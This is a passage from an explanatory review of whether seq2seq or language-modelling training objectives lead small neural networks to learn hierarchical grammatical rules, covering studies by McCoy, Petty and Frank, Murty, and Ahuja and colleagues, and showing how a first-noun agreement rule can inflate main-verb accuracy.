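# Seq2seq and language-modelling objectives: does high out-of-distribution accuracy show that a network learned the intended rule?

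## What are the two objectives, and how does a test reveal which rule a network learned?

Sequence-to-sequence (seq2seq) training and language modelling are two ways of training a neural network on pairs of sentences, such as a statement and its corresponding question. Under the seq2seq objective, the network learns only to produce the second sentence from the first. Under the language-modelling objective, it learns to predict every word of both. To study how grammar can arise from examples, researchers train small networks in both ways on sentences that fit several grammatical rules, then test them on sentences for which the rules give different answers. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) reports such a comparison. When the task was to turn past-tense sentences into the present tense, seq2seq networks scored close to language-modelling networks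 on these test sentences. That would normally be evidence that both had learned to make a verb agree with its subject, but Ahuja and colleagues suspect that the seq2seq networks had not, because a rule that ignores sentence structure could produce the same score.

### What enters the loss

Training adjusts a network's internal numbers so as to reduce a loss, a quantity that measures how far the network's predictions fall short of the training examples. The two objectives differ in which predictions they count. Ahuja and colleagues illustrate this with a pair from the question-formation task, where the network has to turn a statement into a yes/no question. Written as one sequence, the pair has 21 tokens (a token here is a word or a punctuation mark):

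| Positions | Tokens |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | my walrus does move the dogs that do wait . |
| 11 | quest |
| 12–21 | does my walrus move the dogs that do wait ? |

The eleventh token is a marker that tells the network to form a question. It belongs to the input, so the input has eleven tokens and the output ten. Call the tokens $s_1$ to $s_{21}$. The language-modelling loss is

$$L_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{21} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1}),$$

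where $p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct token, given all the tokens before it. A token that gets probability 1 adds nothing to the sum. One that gets probability 1/2 adds about 0.69, and one that gets 1/100 adds about 4.6. The seq2seq loss keeps only the terms for the output:

$$L_{\text{seq2seq}} = -\sum_{i=12}^{21} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1}).$$

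The language-modelling loss is the ten-term seq2seq loss plus eleven terms that measure how well the network predicts the input sentence. The input fully determines the output, so a network can in principle give the correct output a probability of 1, as DuSell and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*. But nothing determines whether "walrus" or "zebra" will follow "my" at the start of a statement, so the eleven input terms never reach zero. A network can lower them only by learning what sentences of this kind tend to look like. Seq2seq training does not push the network to learn this. It changes how the network processes the input only to the extent that the change improves the output.

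### Architecture, and a case in between

Each objective is usually paired with a particular architecture. Most of the networks at issue are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and update it at each layer, using a mechanism called attention to add information from other tokens' vectors. In an encoder-decoder transformer, the encoder processes the input, and each input token can draw on every other. The decoder then generates the output one token at a time, drawing on the encoder's vectors and the output so far. A decoder-only transformer processes input and output as one sequence in a single module, and in the standard version each token can draw only on those before it. Most large language models are now decoder-only, though Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, attribute this mostly to the success of the GPT models and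 not to any lack of capability in the older encoder-decoder design.

Ahuja and colleagues follow the usual pairing, with a decoder-only transformer for language modelling and an encoder-decoder for seq2seq. Their two tense networks therefore differ in architecture and size as well as in the loss. The language-modelling network has 4 layers and 12 million parameters, while the seq2seq network has 6 encoder layers, 6 decoder layers and 25 million parameters. If the two behave differently, the cause could be the loss or these other differences.

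Prefix language modelling helps to separate the two. A single decoder processes input and output as one sequence, as in language modelling, but the loss covers only the output. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) defines the common version, in which tokens in the input (the "prefix") may also draw on later input tokens. Ahuja and colleagues did not allow this in their main experiments because it gave poorer results in early trials. Their prefix networks therefore differ from their language-modelling networks only in leaving the input terms out of the loss, so comparing them shows more clearly what the loss alone contributes.

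The same choice comes up in the training of commercial language models. Pretraining applies the loss to every token, whereas instruction tuning, the later stage in which a model learns to answer requests, normally masks the user's prompt so that only the response counts, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, treat this as a matter of degree. They give prompt tokens a weight $\lambda_p$ and response tokens a weight $\lambda_r$, each between 0 and 1. Applied to the walrus example, and leaving aside a factor that averages over tokens, their loss is

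$$L = -\lambda_p \sum_{i=1}^{11} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1}) \; - \; \lambda_r \sum_{i=12}^{21} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1}).$$

Prompt and output weights of (1, 1) give language modelling, and (0, 1) gives the output-only loss. Across fifteen combinations of five models and three training datasets, the conventional (0, 1) never had the best average over five benchmarks, and (1, 1) had it once. On individual benchmarks, the best prompt weight was above zero in 43 of 75 cases. The input terms can evidently affect what a model learns. However, benchmark averages don't reveal which rule a model follows, so finding that out requires a different kind of test.

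### Where the test comes from

Both losses reward correct tokens regardless of how the network arrives at them, and any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) gives the example of a learner who hears a blue triangle called a "blick". The word could mean "triangle" or "blue object". The evidence fits both meanings equally well, so the choice depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever leads the learner to favour one meaning over the other.

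Linguists have argued about such a bias in children since the 1960s. According to Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus, a child who hears "The man is tall" and "Is the man tall?" could infer several rules. Dupre, in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Innateness and Language*, lists three: move any auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "is", "does" or "can") to the front, move the first one, or move the one that belongs to the main clause. A sentence like "The man who is tall is in the room" distinguishes the main-clause rule from the other two, because they both allow moving the first "is", which yields the ungrammatical "Is the man who tall is in the room?" Chomsky held that children learn the main-clause rule even though they may hear almost no questions formed from such sentences. He concluded that they must have an innate preference for rules that refer to sentence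 structure.

The evidence on children's behaviour is fairly good. Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, elicited yes/no questions from thirty children aged three to five and concluded that children hypothesise structural rules. The poverty of the stimulus is more contested. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, cite an earlier estimate that the decisive sentences make up less than 0.1% of speech to children, but their own count was 0.22%. Some linguists think children hear enough of them. An experimenter who trains a network can avoid this dispute by removing every decisive example from the training data.

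### The three sets of sentences

Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, call the resulting experiment a "poverty of the stimulus" design. The training set is ambiguous because the candidate rules all give the same answer on it. An in-distribution test set, made of new sentences of the same kinds, is used to check that the network has learned the task at all. The generalisation set contains sentences on which the rules give different answers. Ahuja and colleagues use 100,000 training examples for each transformation task, with 1,000 sentences in the in-distribution test set and 10,000 in the generalisation set. The English sentences come from a small artificial grammar; the version McCoy and colleagues built has a vocabulary of 75 words. The networks start from random weights, so no earlier exposure to English can have given them a preference for one of the rules.

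Two of the tasks matter most for what follows. Each sentence in the table comes from the generalisation set. The table shows the output of a hierarchical rule, which uses the phrases of the sentence, and of a linear rule, which uses only word order.

| Task | Input | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | my walrus who doesn't sing does move. | does my walrus who doesn't sing move? (MOVE-MAIN) | doesn't my walrus who sing does move? (MOVE-FIRST) |
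| Tense reinflection | my zebra by the yaks swam. | my zebra by the yaks swims. (AGREE-SUBJECT) | my zebra by the yaks swim. (AGREE-RECENT) |

MOVE-MAIN requires dividing the sentence into a subject phrase, "my walrus who doesn't sing", and a verb phrase, "does move", and then moving the auxiliary that begins the verb phrase to the front of the sentence. MOVE-FIRST only requires scanning from the left for the first auxiliary and moving that one. The two rules produce the same question whenever the subject contains no auxiliary, which is true of every question in the training set. Training statements can have a relative clause on the object ("the dogs that do wait"), where its auxiliary comes after the main one and so doesn't affect either rule, but the statements to be turned into questions never have a relative clause on the subject.

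In tense reinflection, the network must change a past-tense sentence to the present tense. "Swam" can have a singular or plural subject, so the network must use the rest of the sentence to choose between "swims" and "swim". The AGREE-SUBJECT rule makes each verb agree with its grammatical subject, while AGREE-RECENT makes it agree with the nearest noun before it. For "my zebra by the yaks swam", AGREE-SUBJECT gives "swims" and AGREE-RECENT gives "swim". Training uses sentences such as "my zebra by the yak swam", in which both nouns are singular, so both rules give "swims".

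The test sets are designed so that a network that followed the linear rule perfectly would score 100% on the in-distribution test set and 0% on the generalisation set, while one that followed the hierarchical rule would score 100% on both. The test is designed to distinguish only these two rules. Mueller and colleagues note in a footnote that other rules would also transform their sentences correctly, and DuSell and Cotterell describe the linear and hierarchical rules as two among many.

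### Copying examples

Half of the 100,000 training examples are transformations. The other half are identity pairs, in which a different marker at the end of the input signals that the network should copy the sentence unchanged. The transformations have to leave out sentence types such as "my walrus who doesn't sing does move", because turning these into questions would reveal which auxiliary to front. Copying them lets the network see these sentence types without revealing the rule. Without the identity pairs, the network would first see a relative clause on a subject in the test, and a failure there might reflect only unfamiliarity. The tense task has the same arrangement, with past-tense sentences copied unchanged.

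This precaution matters much more for question formation than for tense reinflection. When Ahuja and colleagues removed the identity pairs, language-modelling networks generalised much worse on question formation and about as well as before on tense reinflection. They suspect that this depends on how much the test sentences differ from the training sentences. Without the identity pairs, the network would never encounter the structure of the withheld question-formation sentences, whereas the withheld tense sentences have a familiar structure and only combine singular and plural nouns in a new way. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found the same difference between the tasks in *Sometimes I am a Tree*. They trained question-formation networks from 50 random starting points without any copied sentences that had a relative clause on the subject, and none learned the hierarchical rule. For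 tense reinflection, they judged copying unnecessary and dropped it.

The training data are ambiguous about the transformation, but not about English as a whole. McCoy and colleagues make this point about their own dataset, where a copied statement such as "my zebras by the yak do read" contains the plural "do". The verb agrees with the subject, "zebras", and not with the nearest noun, "yak", which hints that structure matters. The tense data contain no such hint, because past-tense verbs show no agreement and the present-tense sentences that would reveal it are held back from training.

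### What the scores measure

Most of the networks McCoy and colleagues tested cut sentences short and confused similar words, so they rarely produced the exact output of either rule on the generalisation set. Checking whether the whole output was correct was therefore useless for these networks, and McCoy and colleagues used narrower measures. First-word accuracy is the share of generalisation-set questions that begin with the correct auxiliary. Main-verb accuracy is the share of generalisation-set sentences in which the main verb is correct, such as "swims" rather than "swim" in the zebra example.

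The first word is informative only if the two auxiliaries differ, so McCoy and colleagues excluded sentences in which they were the same. They also excluded sentences in which one auxiliary was singular and the other plural, because a network could pick the right one by matching it to the number of the subject, without finding the main clause. The remaining sentences contrast auxiliaries like "does" and "doesn't".

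A low score on these measures is fairly easy to interpret if the network's errors are of the expected kind. Most of McCoy and colleagues' networks began the question with one of the two candidate auxiliaries more than 98% of the time, so a wrong first word nearly always meant MOVE-FIRST. In the tense task, their networks chose the right verb, regardless of its ending, at least 87% of the time, and most of the mistakes were in number. Mueller and colleagues checked this directly for networks trained from scratch by counting the outputs that fitted the linear rule. They found that nearly all outputs fitted either the linear or the hierarchical rule.

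High scores are harder to interpret. In DuSell and Cotterell's experiments, an ordinary transformer trained as a language model on question formation favoured the hierarchical rule when judged by the first word alone, but the linear rule when judged by the complete output. Its first-word score alone would have been at least partly misleading. Main-verb accuracy has a similar weakness because it checks only one verb per sentence. A high value excludes AGREE-RECENT, which would score zero, but it does not exclude rules the test was not designed to detect. In "my zebra by the yaks swam", for example, the subject is also the first noun, so a network that made the verb agree with the first noun would also choose the correct form.

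## Which objective generalises better?

Language modelling generalises better on most of the tasks that researchers have tried. They were slow to notice this because the early experiments all used the seq2seq objective, and the first group to have clear success with transformers had switched to language modelling but attributed its success to other things.

### Recurrent networks

For their 2020 paper, McCoy and colleagues trained more than 3,500 seq2seq networks. Most were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. After each word, the network updates its hidden state, a vector that summarises what it has read so far. The researchers compared three kinds of unit for making this update: the simple recurrent unit, the GRU and the LSTM. They also varied whether and how the decoder used attention, which gives it access to the encoder's earlier hidden states. Without attention,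 the decoder has only the last hidden state. Location-based attention selects input positions without using their contents, whereas content-based attention takes the contents into account.

The table gives median scores on the generalisation set over 100 random starting points. It omits the simple recurrent network without attention, which failed even the in-distribution test.

| Network | Attention | Question formation (first word) | Tense reinflection (main verb) |
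|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | location | 43% | 0% |
| Simple recurrent | content | 64% | 0% |
| GRU | none | 1% | 4% |
| GRU | location | 78% | 0% |
| GRU | content | 17% | 0% |
| LSTM | none | 2% | 4% |
| LSTM | location | 5% | 0% |
| LSTM | content | 1% | 0% |
| Tree-structured GRU | none | 99% | 94% |

The question-formation scores of the sequential networks (all but the last row) follow no obvious pattern. Two combinations favoured MOVE-MAIN, and switching from location-based to content-based attention helped the simple recurrent network but hurt the GRU. Simple recurrent networks with content-based attention scored anywhere from 17% to 90%, depending on their random starting point.

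McCoy and colleagues could explain part of the gap between the GRU and the LSTM. A GRU keeps the values in its hidden state between −1 and 1, whereas part of an LSTM's memory is unlimited. Earlier work had found that unlimited values make counting easier, and a network that can count words can track their linear positions. When McCoy and colleagues limited the LSTM's values, its median with location-based attention rose from 5% to 43%. Removing the limit from the GRU lowered its median from 78% to 54%. Neither change has any clear connection with grammar, which is a reason to be careful in interpreting a preference for MOVE-MAIN.

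McCoy and colleagues required consistency across tasks because a network might come to follow MOVE-MAIN through some accident of the question-formation data, such as the frequency of certain short word sequences. Such an accident would probably not recur in a different task, whereas a general bias towards hierarchical rules should appear wherever such a rule fits the data. On tense reinflection, every sequential network followed AGREE-RECENT, including the GRU that had scored 78% on questions. None had a median main-verb accuracy above 5%. The researchers concluded that a general hierarchical bias did not explain why some of these networks had followed MOVE-MAIN.

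Only the tree-structured network passed on both tasks. Its encoder follows the correct parse, combining the vectors of neighbouring words into phrase vectors, and those into vectors for larger phrases, until one vector represents the whole sentence. The decoder reverses the process. This design did not force the network to generalise hierarchically, because it learned the linear rules almost perfectly when the training data required them. But it needed correct parses, and its scores fell to 5% on questions and 7% on reinflection when McCoy and colleagues replaced them with trees that always branched to the right. An ordinary GRU given text with the correct parse marked in brackets also failed, scoring 35% on questions and 0% on reinflection.

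One sequential network did learn to make verbs agree with their subjects when McCoy and colleagues changed its training data. They trained a GRU on both tasks at once, leaving only reinflection ambiguous, and rewrote the tense sentences with auxiliaries ("did read", "do read") to resemble the question data. Main-verb accuracy rose from 4% to 99%, probably because the copied statements in the question data show verbs agreeing with their subjects. A seq2seq GRU could evidently represent the hierarchical rule for this task, but it did not learn that rule when nothing in the training data distinguished it from the alternative.

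### Transformers trained the same way

Transformers had meanwhile overtaken recurrent networks on many language tasks, including tests of grammar, but those transformers had been trained on enormous amounts of text. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) asked whether the architecture itself favours hierarchical rules. They trained small seq2seq transformers from random weights on ambiguous data, with ten runs per task, and compared them with GRUs and LSTMs.

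The transformers did worse than the recurrent networks. On question formation, their median first-word accuracy was 0.03%, with little variation between runs, compared with 32.9% for GRUs with one type of attention. The transformers had learned the task well, since every type of network averaged at least 95% accuracy on complete in-distribution outputs, but they had learned MOVE-FIRST. On tense reinflection, they systematically followed AGREE-RECENT.

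Petty and Frank added two tasks. In one, the network had to negate a sentence by putting "not" before the main verb. In training, it never had to negate a sentence that began with a subordinate clause, such as "Because the cat will swim the bird will sing". When tested on such sentences, networks of every type overwhelmingly negated the first verb. In the other task, the network had to translate a sentence into a logical formula, which meant identifying whom "himself" refers to in sentences like "The boy by the king sees himself". The transformers nearly always chose the king, the nearest noun. LSTMs without attention did better, with a median of 65.8% for the hierarchical reading.

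Mueller and colleagues also found linear generalisation in seq2seq transformers trained from scratch. By 2022 the evidence seemed to show that ordinary transformers had no hierarchical bias and, if anything, had a linear one.

### Training for longer

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) disputed this in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*. They trained decoder-only transformers as language models on the question-formation and reinflection data of McCoy and colleagues, and on a bracket-matching task. They tried networks of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, with ten random seeds for each depth. (The seed determines chance elements of training, such as the initial weights.) On the two grammatical tasks, they trained for 300,000 steps, long after the networks had stopped improving on sentences like those in the training set.

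Earlier experimenters had used early stopping, which ends training once accuracy on held-out, in-distribution sentences stops rising. Murty and colleagues trained their language models for longer, and generalisation improved. At the early-stopping point, the models averaged below 40% on the generalisation set for question formation and below 50% for reinflection. By the end of training, the averages were approaching 90% and 80%, and several networks were nearly perfect. Murty and colleagues called this structural grokking, after "grokking", an existing term for when a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

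Early stopping is a poor guide here because the held-out sentences fit both the linear rule and the hierarchical one. A network that switches from the linear rule to the hierarchical one gets them all right before and after, so the score used to decide when to stop doesn't change. McCoy and colleagues stopped training after three checks without improvement, provided the network had seen at least 30,000 batches of five examples, which is only one and a half passes through the training set.

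Generalisation also depended on depth. Murty and colleagues counted how many of the ten seeds at each depth ever exceeded 80% on the generalisation set. Most did at an intermediate depth, but very shallow and very deep networks rarely or never did. Petty and Frank had used three layers, and Mueller and colleagues had used either a similarly small number or twelve. Murty and colleagues therefore attributed the earlier failures to stopping training too early and using an unsuitable number of layers.

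Their own figures suggest that the extra training does not fully explain their higher accuracy. If average accuracy at the early-stopping point was near the limits of 40% and 50% they quote, their networks were already far ahead of Petty and Frank's 0.03% before the extra training began. They had also changed the objective from seq2seq to language modelling, but did not discuss this as a possible cause.

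It is still unclear why generalisation comes so late. Ahuja and colleagues, who saw the same delay in their language models, list this as an open question, while Qin and colleagues attribute the delay to competition between training sentences that favour different rules. The delay means that language modelling may not show its advantage if training ends early. DuSell and Cotterell trained much smaller language models, with about 200,000 parameters, only until they converged. Their ordinary transformer favoured the hierarchical rule in German question formation and in turning active sentences into passive ones, but it favoured AGREE-RECENT in a version of tense reinflection that used "do" and "does". Model size could also have contributed to that result, since Ahuja and colleagues' reinflection networks had 60 times as many parameters.

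### Five objectives side by side

Ahuja and colleagues noticed that the transformers reported to fail had been seq2seq networks and the ones reported to succeed had been language models. They set out to test the objective directly, using five objectives and five tasks. Besides language modelling, seq2seq and prefix language modelling, they included two objectives that require only part of the output:

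- **Sequence classification.** The network reads the input and chooses a single label. For question formation, the label is one of the four auxiliaries that could begin the question. For reinflection, it is one of 18 present-tense verb forms.
- **Cloze completion.** The network sees the input and an output with blanks, and fills the blanks. In question formation, the blanks are the places where an auxiliary might stand, and the network can also mark a place as empty.

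The tasks were English question formation, tense reinflection and the three in the table below, which shows a test sentence for each and where the two rules disagree.

| Task | Test sentence | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| German question formation | ihr Molch, der gegessen hat, kann lächeln. ("her newt, who has eaten, can smile") | question begins with "kann" | question begins with "hat" |
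| Passivisation | the zebra upon the yak confused your orangutans. | "your orangutans", the object, becomes the subject | "the yak", the second noun, becomes the subject |
| Simple agreement | my zebra by the yaks … | "swims" is likelier | "swim" is likelier |

Simple agreement involves no transformation. The network trains only on present-tense sentences, and the test compares the probabilities it assigns to the two forms of the verb. The seq2seq objective requires a separate input and output, so Ahuja and colleagues did not use it for this task. They also left out cloze completion for passivisation, because the output differs too much from the input for a few blanks to cover the changes.

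All the transformers had 8 attention heads per layer and vectors of 512 numbers. The seq2seq networks had 25 million parameters on every task, while the others had 18 million in 6 layers, or 12 million for reinflection. Training lasted 300,000 steps, or 24 passes through the data, except on simple agreement, where the training set was smaller and training lasted 200,000 steps, or 32 passes. Ahuja and colleagues ran every combination with five seeds and averaged the results.

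Nearly all the networks scored close to 100% on the in-distribution test sets. On the generalisation sets, only language modelling did well on all five tasks. It averaged about 75% on English question formation and on reinflection (the version published in 2025 gives 76%), and roughly 100% on German question formation and passivisation. Ahuja and colleagues suspect that the German version was easier because its grammar has more varied verb forms and therefore more hints of hierarchical structure. On every task, at least one language-modelling seed reached 100%.

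The other objectives each failed on most of the tasks they were tried on. The two exceptions were prefix language modelling, which did well on passivisation, and seq2seq, which came close to language modelling on tense reinflection. Outside these two cases, none of the five seeds reached 100% with any objective other than language modelling.

The result for sequence classification is weaker evidence than the results for the other objectives. A network that outputs a single label cannot copy a sentence, so the classification networks had to train without identity pairs. Language models generalised worse on question formation when trained without those pairs, so the missing pairs may explain some of the classifiers' trouble with questions.

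To test whether poor settings caused the failures, Ahuja and colleagues retrained the four other objectives on English question formation with different depths (2 to 16 layers), numbers of heads (2 to 32) and vector sizes (64 to 1,024), changing one setting at a time. None matched language modelling's 76%. The closest was prefix language modelling with 12 layers, which averaged 60% over five seeds. Three of those seeds generalised perfectly, so the other two must have scored close to zero.

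That 16-point difference is weak evidence, because with five seeds, a single network switching from one rule to the other moves the average by 20 points. The experiment therefore cannot reliably distinguish prefix language modelling from language modelling at 12 layers, even though the comparison favours the prefix objective because 12 layers was the best of many settings and the language models used the default one. The evidence that seq2seq fails is much stronger. None of its seeds generalised perfectly at any setting on English questions, and changing the depth did not solve the problem on German questions or passivisation.

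### Is it the objective or the architecture?

The language-modelling and seq2seq networks differed in architecture and parameter count as well as loss, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the loss. Parameter count is probably the least important of the three, because much smaller seq2seq networks in the depth sweep also failed. The effects of the loss and the architecture are harder to separate.

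Ahuja and colleagues also compare their language models with prefix networks, which differ only in the loss. The 2024 version of their paper includes a GRU experiment that tests whether the difference between language modelling and seq2seq also appears in recurrent networks.

| Comparison | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling and seq2seq (transformers) | loss, architecture, size | language modelling ahead on questions and passivisation; close on reinflection |
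| Language modelling and prefix language modelling | loss only | language modelling ahead on English questions and reinflection; level on passivisation, and on German questions at some depths |
| Prefix language modelling and seq2seq | architecture and size only | prefix ahead on passivisation, and on German questions at some depths; seq2seq ahead on reinflection |
| Language modelling and seq2seq (GRUs) | loss, and how the network handles input and output | language modelling ahead on English questions, the only task tried |

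The second row supports the view that the loss matters. With architecture and size held constant, networks that also had to predict the input generalised better on English questions at the default settings. But predicting the input isn't always necessary. Prefix networks, which don't predict it, did as well as language models on passivisation and, with a suitable depth, on German questions.

The third row is hard to explain by the loss alone. Prefix language modelling and seq2seq compute the loss on exactly the same tokens, yet on passivisation and German questions the first could match language modelling while the second failed at every depth tried. Seq2seq therefore cannot have failed on these tasks because of its output-only loss. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a loss on the output may sometimes be enough, provided the network is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each token from the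 ones before. But a seq2seq decoder is also autoregressive, so the relevant difference must lie elsewhere, most likely in how the network processes the input.

One possible explanation is the direction of attention. Ahuja and colleagues also tried the usual form of prefix language modelling, in which input tokens can attend to later input tokens, as in an encoder. This version failed on German questions and passivisation, just as seq2seq did. Perhaps access to later tokens makes it less necessary for a network to build up the sentence's structure token by token. The evidence for this is thin, however, because these networks were also unstable on in-distribution sentences in early trials, and that instability may explain their failures.

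The GRU experiment supports the loss as the explanation. Ahuja and colleagues trained two-layer GRUs on English question formation for 300,000 steps. Those trained as language models came to generalise mostly in line with MOVE-MAIN, while the seq2seq ones did not. Self-attention cannot explain this difference, because a GRU has none, and neither can reading direction, because a standard GRU reads from left to right under either objective. The comparison is less controlled than the one with prefix language modelling, because a seq2seq GRU normally has separate parameters for reading the input and writing the output, whereas a language model uses the same ones for both. A recurrent version of prefix language modelling would have removed that difference.

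It is also unclear how much the GRUs had learned, because Ahuja and colleagues scored them on the first word of the question, and a network can choose the right auxiliary without being able to reproduce the rest of the sentence. DuSell and Cotterell's simple recurrent and LSTM language models failed even the in-distribution test. They think the fixed-size hidden state was too small to carry the whole input across to the output. Their networks were small and did not include GRUs, so this doesn't contradict Ahuja and colleagues' result.

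For English questions, the evidence that the loss matters is fairly good, because it comes from both transformers and recurrent networks. For passivisation and German questions, the architecture seems to matter at least as much. Ahuja and colleagues' firmest finding is that the usual pairing of language modelling with a decoder-only transformer, given enough training, generalises hierarchically more consistently than the usual pairing of seq2seq with an encoder-decoder.

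### The exception

Tense reinflection does not fit this pattern. Ahuja and colleagues' seq2seq transformers scored nearly as well on it as their language models. The prefix networks did much worse, even though they had the same loss as the seq2seq networks, computed only on the output. The seq2seq score must therefore depend partly on the encoder-decoder architecture or the size of the network.

The score also conflicts with the earlier result. Petty and Frank had trained seq2seq transformers on tense reinflection, too, and theirs followed AGREE-RECENT. The two experiments differed in many ways:

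| | Petty and Frank | Ahuja and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 3 | 6 in the encoder, 6 in the decoder |
| Attention heads per layer | 4 | 8 |
| Vector size | 128 | 512 |
| Optimiser | SGD, learning rate 0.01 | Adam, learning rate 0.0001 |
| Length of training | up to 100 passes, with early stopping | 24 passes, fixed in advance |
| Present-tense training examples | nothing between subject and verb | phrases allowed between subject and verb if all nouns match in number |

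The optimiser uses the loss to update the network's parameters. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies one learning rate to all of them, while Adam adjusts the step size for each parameter separately.

Early stopping is a plausible explanation, given what Murty and colleagues found, but they studied language models, and seq2seq networks may not change in the same way with long training. The last row of the table may also matter. In the training data that Petty and Frank describe, the noun just before a present-tense verb was always its subject, so their networks could get every training example right by checking the nearest noun. The data used by Ahuja and colleagues included sentences like "my zebra by the yak swims", which give a network some practice with a noun between subject and verb.

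The data can't be the whole explanation, because McCoy and colleagues trained their recurrent seq2seq networks on the same dataset as Ahuja and colleagues, and the networks still followed AGREE-RECENT almost without exception. The published sweeps don't identify the cause either, since they covered only the two question-formation tasks and passivisation. Starting from Petty and Frank's set-up and changing one row of the table at a time would identify it with fairly little compute.

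The seq2seq transformer has not shown a hierarchical bias by the standard of McCoy and colleagues, who asked for consistency across tasks. Their GRU with location-based attention did well on questions and failed on reinflection. The seq2seq transformer did the reverse, which suggests that something particular to the reinflection task raised its score. Ahuja and colleagues suspect the same, because a network could choose the correct main verb in this dataset just by making it agree with the first noun.

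## How can a rule that ignores structure score so well, and which sentences would expose it?

Every sentence in the tense-reinflection data begins with its subject, followed by any modifiers, as in "my zebra by the yaks" or "my zebra that the yaks see". The first noun is therefore always the subject of the main verb, as Ahuja and colleagues point out in an appendix. So AGREE-FIRST, the rule that each verb agrees with the first noun, always gets the main verb right using only word order.

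A network could follow the rule in an even cruder way. In the examples the papers print, every noun has a determiner such as "my" or "the" before it, so the subject is always the second word. The network could get the main verb right by checking whether the second word is singular or plural, without working out which words are nouns.

The generalisation set rules out AGREE-RECENT, which scores 0% on it, but not AGREE-FIRST, which scores 100%, as AGREE-SUBJECT does. In their main text, Ahuja and colleagues write that "only a model consistent with the hierarchical rule" will score 100% on both test sets for all the tasks. That is wrong for tense reinflection scored on the main verb, and their own appendix explains why. A footnote to their results does warn that the seq2seq networks may not be generalising hierarchically. Each network was trained on a single task, so its score on that task has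 to be judged alone, although one could defend the sentence as a claim about all five tasks together, since AGREE-FIRST is no help in forming questions.

It is less certain how well AGREE-FIRST fits the training data. Ahuja and colleagues describe the nouns in each reinflection training sentence as all singular or all plural. If so, a network could make verbs agree with any noun in the sentence and still get every verb right. But the data could fit both AGREE-SUBJECT and AGREE-RECENT without being so uniform. In "my zebra sees the yaks that swim", both of those rules give the correct verbs even though the nouns differ in number, while AGREE-FIRST gives "swims" for the last verb. If the training set contains sentences like this, a network that gets them right can't be using AGREE-FIRST for every verb, though it could still use it for main verbs. Petty and Frank describe restricting only the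 subjects in their version of the data, so their networks may have seen such sentences. That might have made the networks less likely to learn AGREE-FIRST than AGREE-RECENT. Anyone with the datasets could check whether they contain such sentences by counting the present-tense training sentences in which some verb disagrees with the first noun.

### Three rules and one sentence

A sentence with two verbs can separate the rules, provided the verbs have different subjects. Suppose the network has to put "my zebra that the yaks saw swam" into the present tense:

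| Rule | First verb | Main verb | Main verb correct? | Both verbs correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGREE-SUBJECT | see | swims | yes | yes |
| AGREE-RECENT | see | swim | no | no |
| AGREE-FIRST | sees | swims | yes | no |

"Yaks" is the nearest noun before both verbs, so AGREE-RECENT makes both plural. AGREE-FIRST makes both singular, to match "zebra". Main-verb accuracy is measured only on "swims", so AGREE-FIRST gets a perfect score.

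Whether a relative clause can expose AGREE-FIRST depends on its type. In "my zebra that sees the yaks swims", both verbs belong to the zebra, so AGREE-FIRST gets both right and even checking every verb would not expose it. Qin and colleagues call this a subject-type clause, because the main subject is also the subject inside the clause. In an object-type clause, such as "that the yaks see", the main subject is the object and the clause has its own subject. When they divided the reinflection generalisation set by sentence type, they found both types, along with sentences that have a prepositional phrase like "by the yaks". So the test set already contains sentences that can distinguish AGREE-SUBJECT from AGREE-FIRST, but the usual score leaves out the verb needed to do so.

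The same problem affects how to interpret some of Qin and colleagues' own results. They trained language models on reinflection data with different proportions of relative clauses on the subject. When only 5% of the sentences had one, most networks scored below chance on test sentences with a prepositional phrase and around chance on those with a relative clause. When the proportion rose to 50%, most networks succeeded on both. In a further experiment with 30 random seeds, subject-type clauses raised accuracy more than object-type ones. Qin and colleagues interpret these gains as hierarchical generalisation, but they measured main-verb accuracy. With subject-type clauses, unlike object-type ones, both verbs agree with the first noun, so training on them would also reinforce AGREE-FIRST.

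### Why 10,000 test sentences do not help

The generalisation set has 10,000 sentences, which makes a high score on it look like overwhelming evidence. Whether it is depends on which rules one wants to compare. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that a network follows AGREE-SUBJECT, $F$ the hypothesis that it follows AGREE-FIRST, and $x_i$ the verb form it produces for test item $i$. If the network's slips on different items are independent, Bayes' theorem gives

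$$\frac{P(S \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n)}{P(F \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(F)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid S)}{P(x_i \mid F)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before the test. Each factor in the product is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the network's answer was under the two hypotheses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network gives the form its rule requires 95% of the time, whichever rule it follows. For "my zebra by the yaks swam", both rules require "swims", so under either hypothesis that answer has a probability of 0.95 and a slip has a probability of 0.05. The ratio between the hypotheses is therefore 1 whether the network answers correctly or slips. Multiplying 10,000 such ratios together still gives 1, so the odds don't change.

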